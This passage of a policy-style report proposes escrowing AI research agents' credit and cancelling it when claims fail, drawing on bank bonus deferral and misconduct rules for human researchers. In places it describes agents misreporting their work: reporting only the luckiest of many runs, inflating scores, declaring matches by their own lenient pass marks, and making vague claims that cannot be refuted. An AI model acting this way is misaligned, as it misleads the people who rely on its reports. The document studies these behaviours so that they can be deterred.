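d may also understate the harm from waiting, since the Indian loan officers reacted to a 90-day delay much more strongly than ordinary discounting would predict. For a model in training, the developer can store the work and set d to 1, so the main drawback of waiting is slower learning.

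### How long bad research takes to surface

Retractions are the largest source of data on how long bad research lasts. *Slaying the Undead* (Joëts and Mignon, 2025) covers 25,480 retracted articles. Journals retracted a quarter of them within 285 days of publication, half within 640 days and three-quarters within 1,387 days, or 3.8 years. The slowest retraction took 81 years.

This looks much like the discovery curve for UK banks, where 70% of known problems surfaced within four years. It also has the same flaw, because it leaves out bad papers that have not been retracted. Journals retracted a record of more than 10,000 papers in 2023, but *How Ten Publishers Retract Research* (2026) notes that observers regard this as a small part of the problem.

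Dishonest work tends to take longer to retract than honest mistakes. Joëts and Mignon found that data fabrication significantly delayed retraction. In *Retractions in Rheumatology*, the median time to retraction was 18 months for misconduct and 13 months for data errors, and 18% of all retractions took more than five years. A laboratory that based its waiting period on honest mistakes would therefore release credit too early for some of the worst claims.

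Many claims are never checked. *Reproducibility of clinical research in critical care* found that researchers had tried to reproduce the evidence for only 42% of the clinical practices it examined. The first attempt appeared an average of 4.6 years after the original study. Of the 63 practices with a finished attempt, 35 had inconsistent results. *Estimating the replicability of highly cited clinical research (2004–2018)* found an eligible replication for only 24 of 89 highly cited studies.

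Much of the delay in research comes before anyone starts checking a claim, and a laboratory can shorten that wait by ordering a check the day it receives the claim.

### How quickly someone can check a claim

Some checks are slow even when people start promptly. *Challenges for assessing replicability in preclinical cancer biology* (Errington, Denis and colleagues, 2021) describes a plan to repeat 193 experiments from 53 papers. The team completed 50 of the experiments. The process took 197 weeks on average, including 90 weeks of experimental work, and cost about $53,000 per experiment. None of the 193 experiments was described well enough for the team to repeat it without asking the original researchers for details.

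Most machine-learning research needs only computers, and AI agents can now repeat some of it in under an hour. In *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference* (Dong, Zhang and Zheng, 2026), an agent ran authors' code and compared the output with their papers. In repeat audits of ten papers, it took a median of 40 minutes per paper. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) found that the best agent could rerun released code correctly on all 39 test tasks.

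Agents can also do more than rerun code. Hans and Bilionis (2026), in *Coding-agents can replicate scientific machine learning papers*, had an agent rebuild four papers three times each without the authors' code, which took between 1.2 and 13 hours. In *When AI Analysts Disagree* (2026), agents tested whether the findings of ten management studies held up under other reasonable analyses of the same data, at a median cost of $56 per paper.

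| Check | Example | Time | Cost | A fault it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rerun the released code | Dong and colleagues | Median of 40 minutes per paper | Not reported in dollars | A score that depended on a lucky random start |
| Try other analyses of the same data | *When AI Analysts Disagree* | 2.0–4.9 hours of agent time per paper | $28–96 per paper | Flawed data |
| Rebuild the method without the code | Hans and Bilionis | 1.2–13.0 hours per run | Not reported in dollars | A method that fails on new problems |
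| Collect new laboratory data | Errington and colleagues | 197 weeks on average | About $53,000 per experiment | An effect that disappears in wider use |

The last column matters as much as the speed. In the earlier example, an agent tries 20 variants and reports the luckiest. Rerunning its code with the same saved random settings will reproduce the lucky score, so F stays at zero for that fault however many times the laboratory repeats the check. Only fresh random starts will expose it.

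Other claims take longer to test. No agent can confirm in an afternoon that a training method still helps in much larger models, or that a system stays reliable over months of use. Abid's *What We Learned by Reproducing 2,200 papers from ICML* describes a 19-day event at which 1,221 people used coding agents to examine papers from a leading machine-learning conference. The confirmed problems included counterexamples that the original experiments had been too short to reveal. A laboratory therefore needs a separate discovery curve for each kind of fault.

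### When the check is wrong

Fast checks by AI agents also fail for reasons unrelated to the claim, which raises f. In their first audit, Dong and colleagues' agent checked 133 tables and figures and produced no result for 85. In 68 of those 85, it found no reason to ask the authors for anything. For example, an agent may run out of time, or the authors may have said in advance that their data are private. A laboratory that cancelled credit after every unsuccessful run would have penalized the authors in all 68 cases.

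*RECLAIM* (Salunkhe, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tested whether four models could reproduce one result from each of 100 recent papers. Even when the code, data and trained weights were public, the best model reproduced only 41% of the results. Without code, the best rate was 15%. Each run cost about $12, but each confirmed reproduction cost $66 because many runs failed. The team left out Claude, GPT and Gemini because of the cost, so the strongest models would probably do better.

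If all of those papers were sound, a laboratory that treated every failed run as a failed claim would have an f of 0.59. Even if the check failed 95% of bad claims, the laboratory would have to hold 30.9 to make care worthwhile (with c = 10 and d = 0.90), compared with 12.3 if f were 0.05. It makes more sense to treat a failed run as inconclusive until someone has shown that the claim is at fault.

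A second check can help. At the event Abid described, teams reached conflicting results on 242 papers, and some apparent refutations turned out to be wrong. Suppose a single check catches 90% of bad claims but wrongly fails 20% of sound ones. If the laboratory cancels credit only after two failures, it catches 81% of bad claims and wrongly fails 4% of sound ones, so F − f rises from 0.70 to 0.77. This works only if the two checks make independent mistakes, which two copies of the same model may not.

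Agents can also be too lenient. The models in Salunkhe and colleagues' study reported success in 128 runs, but a separate model that examined the logs and outputs confirmed only 73 of them. Hans and Bilionis' agent recorded a match for all 158 results it tried to reproduce, using pass marks it had chosen itself. One of these matches had an error of 4.8%, although the original paper's accuracy implied a limit of 1%.

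How many claims pass depends heavily on the standard used, even when people do the checking. In *Investigating the replicability of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026), researchers repeated tests of 274 published claims and found a statistically significant effect in the original direction for 151 (55%). They also judged success in thirteen ways, and the success rate ranged from 29% to 75%. A stricter standard catches more bad claims but also fails more sound ones, so the laboratory should choose it before the work begins.

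A laboratory could estimate its own F and f by slipping claims with known answers into the queue. If it plants 40 flawed claims and 40 sound ones, and the check fails 28 of the flawed and 2 of the sound, its estimates are F = 0.70 and f = 0.05, the values in the first illustration. But with only 40 flawed claims, the true F could plausibly be anywhere from 0.55 to 0.82. The credit needed would then be between 14.4 and 22.2, so a cautious laboratory would hold about 22 instead of 17.1.

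### When to release the credit

Banks release deferred pay on fixed dates, usually in yearly instalments. A laboratory could do the same, or it could release credit as soon as a check is complete. The table compares these schedules at c = 10 and f = 0.05. All values are illustrative.

| Release | d | F | Credit to hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| All at an early date | 0.925 | 0.45 | 27.0 |
| All at a later date | 0.90 | 0.70 | 17.1 |
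| Half at each date | 0.925, then 0.90 | 0.45, then 0.70 | 20.9 |
| When a two-day check is complete | 0.99 | 0.90 | 11.9 |

A fixed release date is easy to plan around and suits faults that surface by themselves, such as a tool that breaks in use. But the date is not tied to the evidence, so the operator may be kept waiting after the check has finished, or the laboratory may release the credit before the check is complete. UK banks freeze awards during an investigation, and a laboratory could likewise extend the date while a check is running.

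Releasing half the credit at each date gets some to the operator sooner, but the laboratory has to hold more in total because the first half faces a weaker test. Staged release makes more sense when each stage follows a different check. Suppose careful work takes 10 units of credit, with 2 for making the code complete and 8 for running enough random starts. If a two-day rerun catches incomplete code as reliably as in the table's last row, the laboratory can hold 2.4 units until that rerun and 13.7 until a later test with fresh random starts, at the odds in the second row. The total is 16.1, compared with 17.1 if all the credit depended on the later test, and the operator gets part of it within days.

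Releasing credit when a check is complete requires the least credit in this example, but only because the check is quick and good. If the only reliable test takes four years, the operator still waits four years. This schedule also gives agents a reason to prefer claims that are quick to check over more important ones that are slow to check. The laboratory could offset that by giving more credit for the slower claims. It would still need a final date in case nobody finishes the check.

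### Claims nobody checks

If a laboratory checks only some claims, F and f both shrink in proportion to the share it checks. Suppose d = 0.90, c = 10, and a check catches 90% of bad claims and wrongly fails 5% of sound ones. The laboratory then needs to hold 13.1 units of credit if it checks every claim, and 48.4 if it checks 27%, which is the share of highly cited clinical studies that had an eligible replication.

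The laboratory must also decide whether to release or cancel the credit for the 73% of claims that go unchecked. If it releases the credit at the end of the wait, careful work earns the operator 43 on average and careless work earns 33. If it cancels the credit, the averages are about 11 and about 1. The gap is 10 in both cases, which equals the cost of care. The choice doesn't affect whether careful work is worthwhile for the operator, as long as sound and bad claims are equally likely to be checked.

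The choice between cancelling unchecked credit and paying it by default affects who will take part. Under the cancellation rule, an operator who pays for care has only about 1 left for the project's other costs. Cancelling also lets the laboratory save money by not checking. Paying by default is better on both counts, but it makes topics that nobody will check more attractive to careless operators.

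A random draw solves much of this problem. The laboratory waits until operators have submitted their claims, draws 27% of them to check, and releases the credit for the rest immediately. The credit needed to make care worthwhile is still 48.4 per claim, but the laboratory never holds most of it. Operators must not be able to predict the draw, and the laboratory can no longer withhold credit if a fault later appears in an undrawn claim.

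The Institute for Progress (IFP), a US think tank, lists four factors that determine whether a replication is worth funding: the chance of overturning the finding, how much attention the finding would otherwise get, how much of that attention a failed replication would prevent, and the cost. Suppose a claim has a 20% chance of being wrong and will lead to 50 further experiments at $100 each, half of which a failed check would prevent. Checking it saves $500 on average. Checking a claim that has a 60% chance of being wrong but leads to only one such experiment saves $30 on average. If a check costs $60, the laboratory should check the first claim and skip the second unless the random draw selects it. Without that draw, operators would soon learn that they could get obscure claims wrong without being caught.

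Laboratories can also pay for more checking. Hugging Face, the company behind the event Abid described, offered $4,000 in computing credit for the best reproductions. Its staff would read the records before confirming the winners, according to the company's *Reproducing ICML 2026*. Another option is to train agents to do the checking. The agent in *Training AI Scientists to Replicate Research* (2026) practiced on 310 figures from 100 papers, with an automated judge's grades as its reward. An agent trained this way could inherit any blind spots in the judge, so people would still need to examine a sample of the agent's verdicts.

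If there is no affordable way to check the work, F is close to zero and holding credit achieves almost nothing. The laboratory could instead pay a modest fee for work it can inspect, such as complete data and a record of every run, and pay nothing extra for an impressive result.

### How much to pay at once

If a laboratory holds all credit for every claim, new agents will run out of resources. Suppose an agent starts with 50 units of computing budget, and each project takes a week and uses 10. If the laboratory holds all credit for 12 weeks, the agent spends its budget by the end of week 5 and then sits idle for eight weeks, however good its work is, until its first credit arrives at the end of week 13. An agent that had saved 130 units from earlier projects would never have to stop. A long hold therefore favors established agents over new ones that may be better.

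Paying part of the credit immediately is the obvious remedy, but it encourages worthless claims. The escrow condition compares careful and careless work on the same project, but an agent can also produce junk in bulk. Suppose a junk claim costs 5 to produce. With the two-day check from the earlier table, it has a 10% chance of collecting the held credit. To keep junk unprofitable, the laboratory can pay at most about 3.3 immediately out of an award of 20, and only about 1.2 out of an award of 40. It has to hold 83% of the smaller award and 97% of the larger. Above an award of about 50, junk is profitable even if the laboratory holds everything, and only a better check or a charge for submitting will stop it.

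New agents can keep working while their credit is on hold if the laboratory gives them computing time for a named project instead of credit they can spend freely. They then earn nothing immediately by producing junk. The laboratory would have to monitor how they use the time, and could begin with small projects.

### Which banking terms carry over

The UK rule of deferring a larger share of larger bonuses would work well for research credit, because large immediate payments make junk claims profitable. The UK's percentages, however, are a poor guide, since deferring 40% or 60% would be too little in the example above, where a worthless claim costs only 5 to make. Banks' exemption for small bonuses is also a poor model, because an operator could split one large claim into many small ones or register new agents, and a banker cannot easily do either.

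Laboratories can also do as the PRA does and look at how quickly problems come to light before deciding how long to hold credit. They are better placed to do this than a bank regulator, because they can order checks, plant claims with known answers and update their estimates every few months.

The four-year term that the PRA chose for UK banks, partly to match other countries, is a poor model for research credit. Three-quarters of eventual retractions happen within about four years, and the cancer replications took nearly as long, but neither figure applies to a benchmark score that an agent can test with fresh random starts in a day. For a biology experiment that needs new animals, four years could be too short.

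A longer wait is generally worthwhile only while d × (F − f) is still rising. Suppose a laboratory's checks expose 90% of bad claims within ten days and 92% within thirty, while d falls from 0.99 to 0.97 and f stays at 0.05. The extra twenty days would reduce the credit it has to hold only from 11.88 to 11.85, so the laboratory should release the credit on day ten.

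## When and how to reverse research credit

Holding back credit makes operators more careful only if the laboratory cancels it when claims fail. The laboratory must also decide what to do with credit it has already given, and whether an operator should lose as much credit for bad luck as for fraud. Universities and research funders have faced the same questions with human researchers.

### Refunds and forfeits in research

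In 2016 Michael Rosenblatt, chief medical officer of the drug company Merck, suggested that universities offer companies a "full or partial money-back guarantee" on research that nobody could reproduce. Reichman (2016), in *Big Pharma, "Money-Back Guarantees," and Academic Freedom*, quotes Rosenblatt's estimate that a company spends $500,000 to $2 million trying to repeat an academic result. The blogger deevybee (2016) pointed out that companies would also have given universities extra money to make the research more reliable, for example by repeating experiments before handing over the results.

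A research center executive objected that few public universities would have the money, or probably the legal authority, to sign a money-back guarantee. The cardiologist Eric Topol argued that there were better ways to make research reproducible, according to Medical Xpress' *Money back guarantees for non-reproducible results?* (2016). Rosenblatt was proposing his own idea, not Merck's policy, and no university appears to have adopted it.

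Funders do recover grant money after misconduct. Duke University agreed to pay the US government $112.5 million to settle allegations related to research misconduct, according to the EPA Office of Inspector General's *Duke University Agrees to Pay U.S. $112.5 Million*. Northwestern University paid $2.3 million after reporting that a former researcher had allegedly falsified work funded by the National Institutes of Health (NIH), according to HHS OIG's *Northwestern University Agreed to Pay $2.3 Million*. The US Department of Justice announced that the Dana-Farber Cancer Institute had agreed to pay $15 million over allegedly false statements about NIH grants. In all three cases the government alleged false claims or misconduct, and a failed replication alone would not have been enough.

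China's national rules, the Ministry of Science and Technology's *科研失信行为调查处理规则* (2022), let funders cancel a project won through misconduct and recover money they have already paid out. The rules also cover prize money. The National Natural Science Foundation of China penalized 26 researchers in April 2025 and made some of them return grants, according to Retraction Watch's *Chinese funding agency sanctions 26 researchers in latest misconduct report* (2025). In August 2026, the foundation ordered four prominent academics to return more than 10 million yuan (about $1.5 million) and barred them from applying for three to seven years, according to ThePrint's *China sacks 4 top professors, launches sweeping crackdown against academic misconduct* (2026).

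Clear cases of institutions reclaiming publication bonuses after a retraction are hard to find. Guangxi Medical University describes the closest case, in which a hospital in Shandong took back the publication and editing fees it had reimbursed for a fabricated paper. Another hospital in the province punished at least 35 scientists with measures such as grant bans and delayed promotions, but Retraction Watch's *Chinese hospital sanctioned at least 35 scientists for research misconduct* (2022) mentions no recovered bonuses.

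Some automated markets use deposits instead of refunds. On the prediction market Polymarket, for example, people who propose the answer to a question have had to post a bond. If nobody disputes the answer in time, it stands and they get the bond back. Anyone who disputes it must also post a bond, and then a vote decides the answer and the loser forfeits money. This system has settled many questions, but they concern public facts such as election results, which are much easier to establish than whether a research claim is sound.

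### Three grades of failure

No laboratory appears to have used a scheme that holds an AI agent's research credit in escrow and cancels it if a claim fails. The table is therefore a proposal, mainly for operators and the agents they run.

| What the check finds | Credit held for this claim | Credit already given for it | Credit held for other claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated results or hidden use of test questions | Cancel all | Recover all | Cancel some or all, and recheck the claims |
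| Careless error | Cancel all | Leave | Leave, but check more of the claims |
| Honest work that fails to replicate | Cancel any bonus for the result, but pay for the work | Leave | Leave |

Fabrication needs a heavier penalty because it takes little effort. Suppose a fabricated claim takes no effort to produce, puts 20 units of credit in escrow and has a 50% chance of exposure. If the laboratory cancels only those 20 units, the operator still gains 10 on average. The penalty has to be at least 20 units more to remove the gain, and the laboratory can take them from credit it holds for the operator's other claims. UK banks can similarly cut unvested awards from other years.

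If the laboratory cancelled only half the credit after a careless error, it would have to hold twice as much to make care worthwhile, or 34.2 instead of 17.1 in the earlier example. Leniency is more useful for operators who report their own errors. If a check exposes 70% of bad claims, an operator who stays silent keeps 30% of the credit on average, so the laboratory should let one who reports the error keep slightly more, such as 35%. Even if every careless operator discovered and reported the error, the credit needed would rise only to 18.5.

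Chinese institutions can already reduce or waive the penalty when authors retract a paper before anyone complains and the paper has done little harm. *Reckoning with Retractions in Research Funding Reviews* (Xu and Hu, 2025) proposes a formula for how long to ban researchers from funding after a retraction. The ban would be shorter for honest errors and for researchers who started the retraction themselves, and longer for those who hid the retraction from a funder.

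Telling carelessness from fraud is difficult with people, and institutions handle it differently. Columbia University excludes honest error from its definition of misconduct. At Sun Yat-sen University in China, a researcher whose paper contained several data errors and whose records were irregular lost two posts and some professional rank (Zou, 2026, *Sun Yat-sen University researchers penalized following misconduct probe*).

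A laboratory can log everything an agent does, which banks and universities cannot do with their staff. The agent's intentions may still be unclear, as they were when two models inflated their scores in Epoch AI's test, so grading the agent on what it did and disclosed is more practical. An agent that made 40 training runs and reported only the best has hidden something important, whatever it intended.

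### Should honest failures cost credit?

The gene-editing researcher Han Chunyu lost credit even though investigators found no fraud. In 2016 he reported that an enzyme called NgAgo could edit human genes accurately. Laboratories in several countries could not reproduce the result, and he retracted the paper the next year. *Scientist cleared of falsifying results* (Zhang, 2018) reports that the university found no evidence of intentional falsification but still revoked all the titles, awards and grants that came from the paper. Han's team admitted flaws in the design, so the failure was not purely bad luck.

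One argument for reversing credit regardless of fault is that nobody has to investigate who was to blame. The US restatement rule for executive pay is easier to apply for the same reason. People who rely on a false claim lose just as much if the mistake was honest. An operator that knows it will lose credit for any failure also has a reason to run an extra test before reporting.

The argument against reversing credit is that even careful work sometimes fails, just as careful lenders sometimes make bad loans. Reichman warned that Rosenblatt's refunds would deter scientists from pursuing promising but uncertain ideas. A replication can also be wrong, since a small one might have only a 70% chance of detecting a real effect. A laboratory that cancelled credit after every such failed replication would then penalize 30% of sound claims.

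In the earlier example, care costs 10, a unit of held credit is worth 0.90 to the operator, and the check exposes 70% of bad claims. Raising the share of sound claims that wrongly fail from 5% to 30% has this effect on the credit needed:

10 / (0.90 × (0.70 − 0.05)) = 17.1

10 / (0.90 × (0.70 − 0.30)) = 27.8

Honest operators then lose 30% of their held credit on average, or 8.3 out of 27.8. If the laboratory still holds only 17.1, careful work earns the operator a net 0.8 and careless work earns 4.6, so the scheme encourages carelessness.

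Cancelling credit only after two independent replications fail would reduce honest operators' losses to 9%. But it would expose only 49% of bad claims, so the laboratory would still need to hold 27.8. A larger replication that rarely misses a real effect would help more.

Requiring proof of fault lets some careless operators escape. If investigators wrongly blame 2% of careful operators, the laboratory will have to hold more than 27.8 unless investigators can prove fault in at least 42% of careless projects. If they can prove it in only 25%, the laboratory will have to hold 48.3. Requiring proof of fault therefore suits agents with complete logs, while a rule that doesn't require it suits claims that an inexpensive, reliable test can settle.

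Reversing credit when no one was at fault is easier to justify for a model in training than for a banker, because a low score gives the model something to learn from and causes no financial hardship. But the model may still learn to avoid ambitious claims if they fail more often than trivial ones.

### Taking back credit already given

A laboratory that has already given credit can respond in four ways.

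| Response | What it can undo | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Give the model a negative score later | Some of the tendency that the reward strengthened | Other changes to the model since the reward |
| Retrain the model without the bad example | The example's effect on the model | Any use other people made of the claim |
| Lower the agent's rating | Its unearned reputation | Computing time it has already used |
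| Charge the operator | The operator's financial gain | What the model learned |

Suppose a model inflates half of its claims, and a reward for one of them raises the share to 55%. If the laboratory immediately applies an equal and opposite score, the simple training formula described earlier brings the share back only to about 50.5%, because the formula changes a behavior less once it has become more common. If the verdict arrives a month later, the model may have been rewarded for many more inflated claims, and a single negative score will leave most of the effect of those rewards in place.

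Retraining is the only response that removes the example's effect on the model by design. The laboratory returns to a copy of the model saved before the reward and repeats the training that followed. If it gave the reward on day 100 and discovered the error on day 130, it has to repeat 30 days of training. Deleting the bad record is not enough, because what the model learned from it shaped its later attempts. Researchers have developed ways to remove an example's influence that take less computation, but models sometimes recover, after a little more training, what they were supposed to forget.

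A lower rating works only if the people who award credit look at it. Xu and Hu cite research finding that retractions had no significant effect on reviews of funding applications. Yet a researcher's record does seem to help predict future retractions. Xu and Hu also cite an estimate that 3–5% of researchers with one retraction will have another within five years, compared with 26–37% of those with five.

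Charging the operator can recover the laboratory's money if the operator still has it. After Han's case, a commentary republished in China Daily's *Academic's probe leaves questions unanswered* (2018) asked how the university would return grant money it had already spent on equipment or buildings. A deposit avoids this problem, but small operators may be unable to afford one.

Nobody appears to have tested any of these responses on an agent that had earned credit for a false research claim. The evidence that reversal works on agents is therefore much weaker than the evidence that institutions can take money back from people.

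### When several agents share the work

One agent might plan a study, another run it and a third write it up. Suppose carelessness by any of them makes the claim bad, and care costs each of them 10. Each agent then needs about 17.1 at stake to have enough reason to be careful. If the laboratory holds 17.1 for the whole project and splits it equally, each has only 5.7 to lose, which is too little.

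Penalizing all three whenever the claim fails also weakens the incentive, because careful agents lose credit for their colleagues' mistakes. If each colleague has a 10% chance of being careless, the amount needed rises from 17.1 to 21.1 per agent. Keeping logs that identify which agent made the error avoids most of this increase.

Universities already divide blame this way. China Daily reported that Shanghai University dismissed one researcher, removed the corresponding author as dean of an institute, and gave disciplinary warnings to two others for poor oversight. When nobody can tell who was responsible, Xu and Hu suggest treating all the authors equally or holding the lead authors responsible.

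But institutions may disagree about how to penalize shared work. In the case of the 35 hospital scientists, Retraction Watch found that some co-authors at other institutions received only a public reprimand. A laboratory that uses agents from several operators should therefore agree with those operators in advance how to divide any loss of credit.

If one operator runs all three agents, the laboratory can charge the operator and let it find the fault. In the American settlements, the institutions likewise paid for what their researchers had allegedly done. A professor quoted in Times Higher Education's *Crackdown on Chinese research misconduct ‘not a game changer’* said that Chinese universities had long had their own responsibility for academic integrity.

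### Disputes, appeals and deadlines

The laboratory should freeze held credit as soon as a check fails, just as UK banks freeze bonuses during an investigation. But a rival could then file a baseless complaint to tie up an operator's credit. Chinese institutions accept complaints only if they contain specific facts and evidence or leads that investigators can verify. A laboratory could also ask complainants for a small deposit and freeze only the credit for the disputed claim.

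Under the rules of China's Ministry of Science and Technology, investigators have six months. In especially major and complex cases, the head of the institution can approve an extension, generally of no more than six months. The researcher then has 15 working days to appeal. If the institution accepts the appeal, a new team or an outside body must review the case, normally within 90 working days, and a higher authority can review it once more. If every stage took the maximum time, a case could last almost two years.

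Such a procedure would be far too slow for a claim that an agent can retest in an hour. A laboratory could instead give the operator two weeks to contest the result, then send the claim and the full logs to a different checker. A biology experiment would need longer. If the appeal succeeds, the laboratory should release the credit and add some for the delay, so that honest operators don't bear the loss from its mistake.

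Whoever decides whether to reverse credit should not gain from reversing it. Reichman asked who would judge whether a drug company was telling the truth when it said it could not reproduce a result and wanted its money back. A laboratory that keeps forfeited credit has the same conflict of interest, which it could reduce by spending the credit on further replications.

A developer that judges its own agents has the opposite incentive. Xu and Hu analyzed 1,000 retraction notices and concluded that journals, universities and integrity bodies punish researchers only occasionally or lightly. They partly blame the cost of investigations, the risk of lawsuits and the fear of bad publicity. The final decision should therefore go to someone outside both the laboratory and the operator, and that person should not rely on the model that produced the claim.

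Operators also need to know when their credit can no longer be reversed, but one deadline will not suit every kind of failure, because fraud often takes longer to surface than honest mistakes. In 2011, China withdrew a technology prize won in a 2005 competition and demanded the money back, according to Physics Today's *China revokes technology prize, alleging fraud* (2011). A laboratory could stop reversing credit for carelessness when the escrow ends but allow several more years for fabrication. It should correct the public record whenever it discovers an error, even after the deadline for reversing credit.

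### How agents and operators could avoid losing credit

An agent could make its claims too vague to refute. "The method often improves reasoning" is almost impossible to refute, but a check could refute "the method raises the average score on this benchmark by at least two points over ten random starts". If a check would expose only 10% of bad vague claims and wrongly fail 1% of sound ones, the laboratory would have to hold 123 units to make care worthwhile. The laboratory should give no extra credit for a result unless the agent has stated what would count as failure.

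An operator could also obstruct the check by withholding code or data. For one of the hospital papers, the researchers gave the journal only part of their raw data and then stopped replying. Chinese institutions impose heavier penalties on researchers who hide or destroy evidence, and Xu and Hu would treat an unexplained retraction as the worst kind of misconduct. A laboratory can prevent most obstruction by requiring the code, data and logs before it puts any credit in escrow. If some data must stay private, the operator should arrange another way to check them before submitting the claim.

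A human researcher cannot easily escape a bad record, but an operator can register a new agent in minutes. The new agent has no other credit for the laboratory to cancel, so a new operator would need to post a deposit of 20 in the earlier fabrication example, where exposure had to carry a further penalty of 20. The laboratory should attach ratings and penalties to the company or person behind the agent, and verify who that is. This makes a fresh start harder, although an operator could still set up another company.

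Operators can also bargain for more of their credit upfront, much as banks raised fixed pay when regulators restricted bonuses. Suppose one laboratory awards 200 units of credit for each claim that survives replication, and another awards 100 immediately for any claim that looks good. If the wait doesn't matter to them, operators whose claims survive 60% of the time will prefer the first laboratory, where they average 120 per claim. Those whose claims survive 30% of the time would average only 60 there, so they will choose the second. The second laboratory therefore attracts the less reliable operators, though the first may still lose good ones who cannot wait for credit. Giving those operators computing time for a named project, as suggested earlier for new agents, could help keep them.
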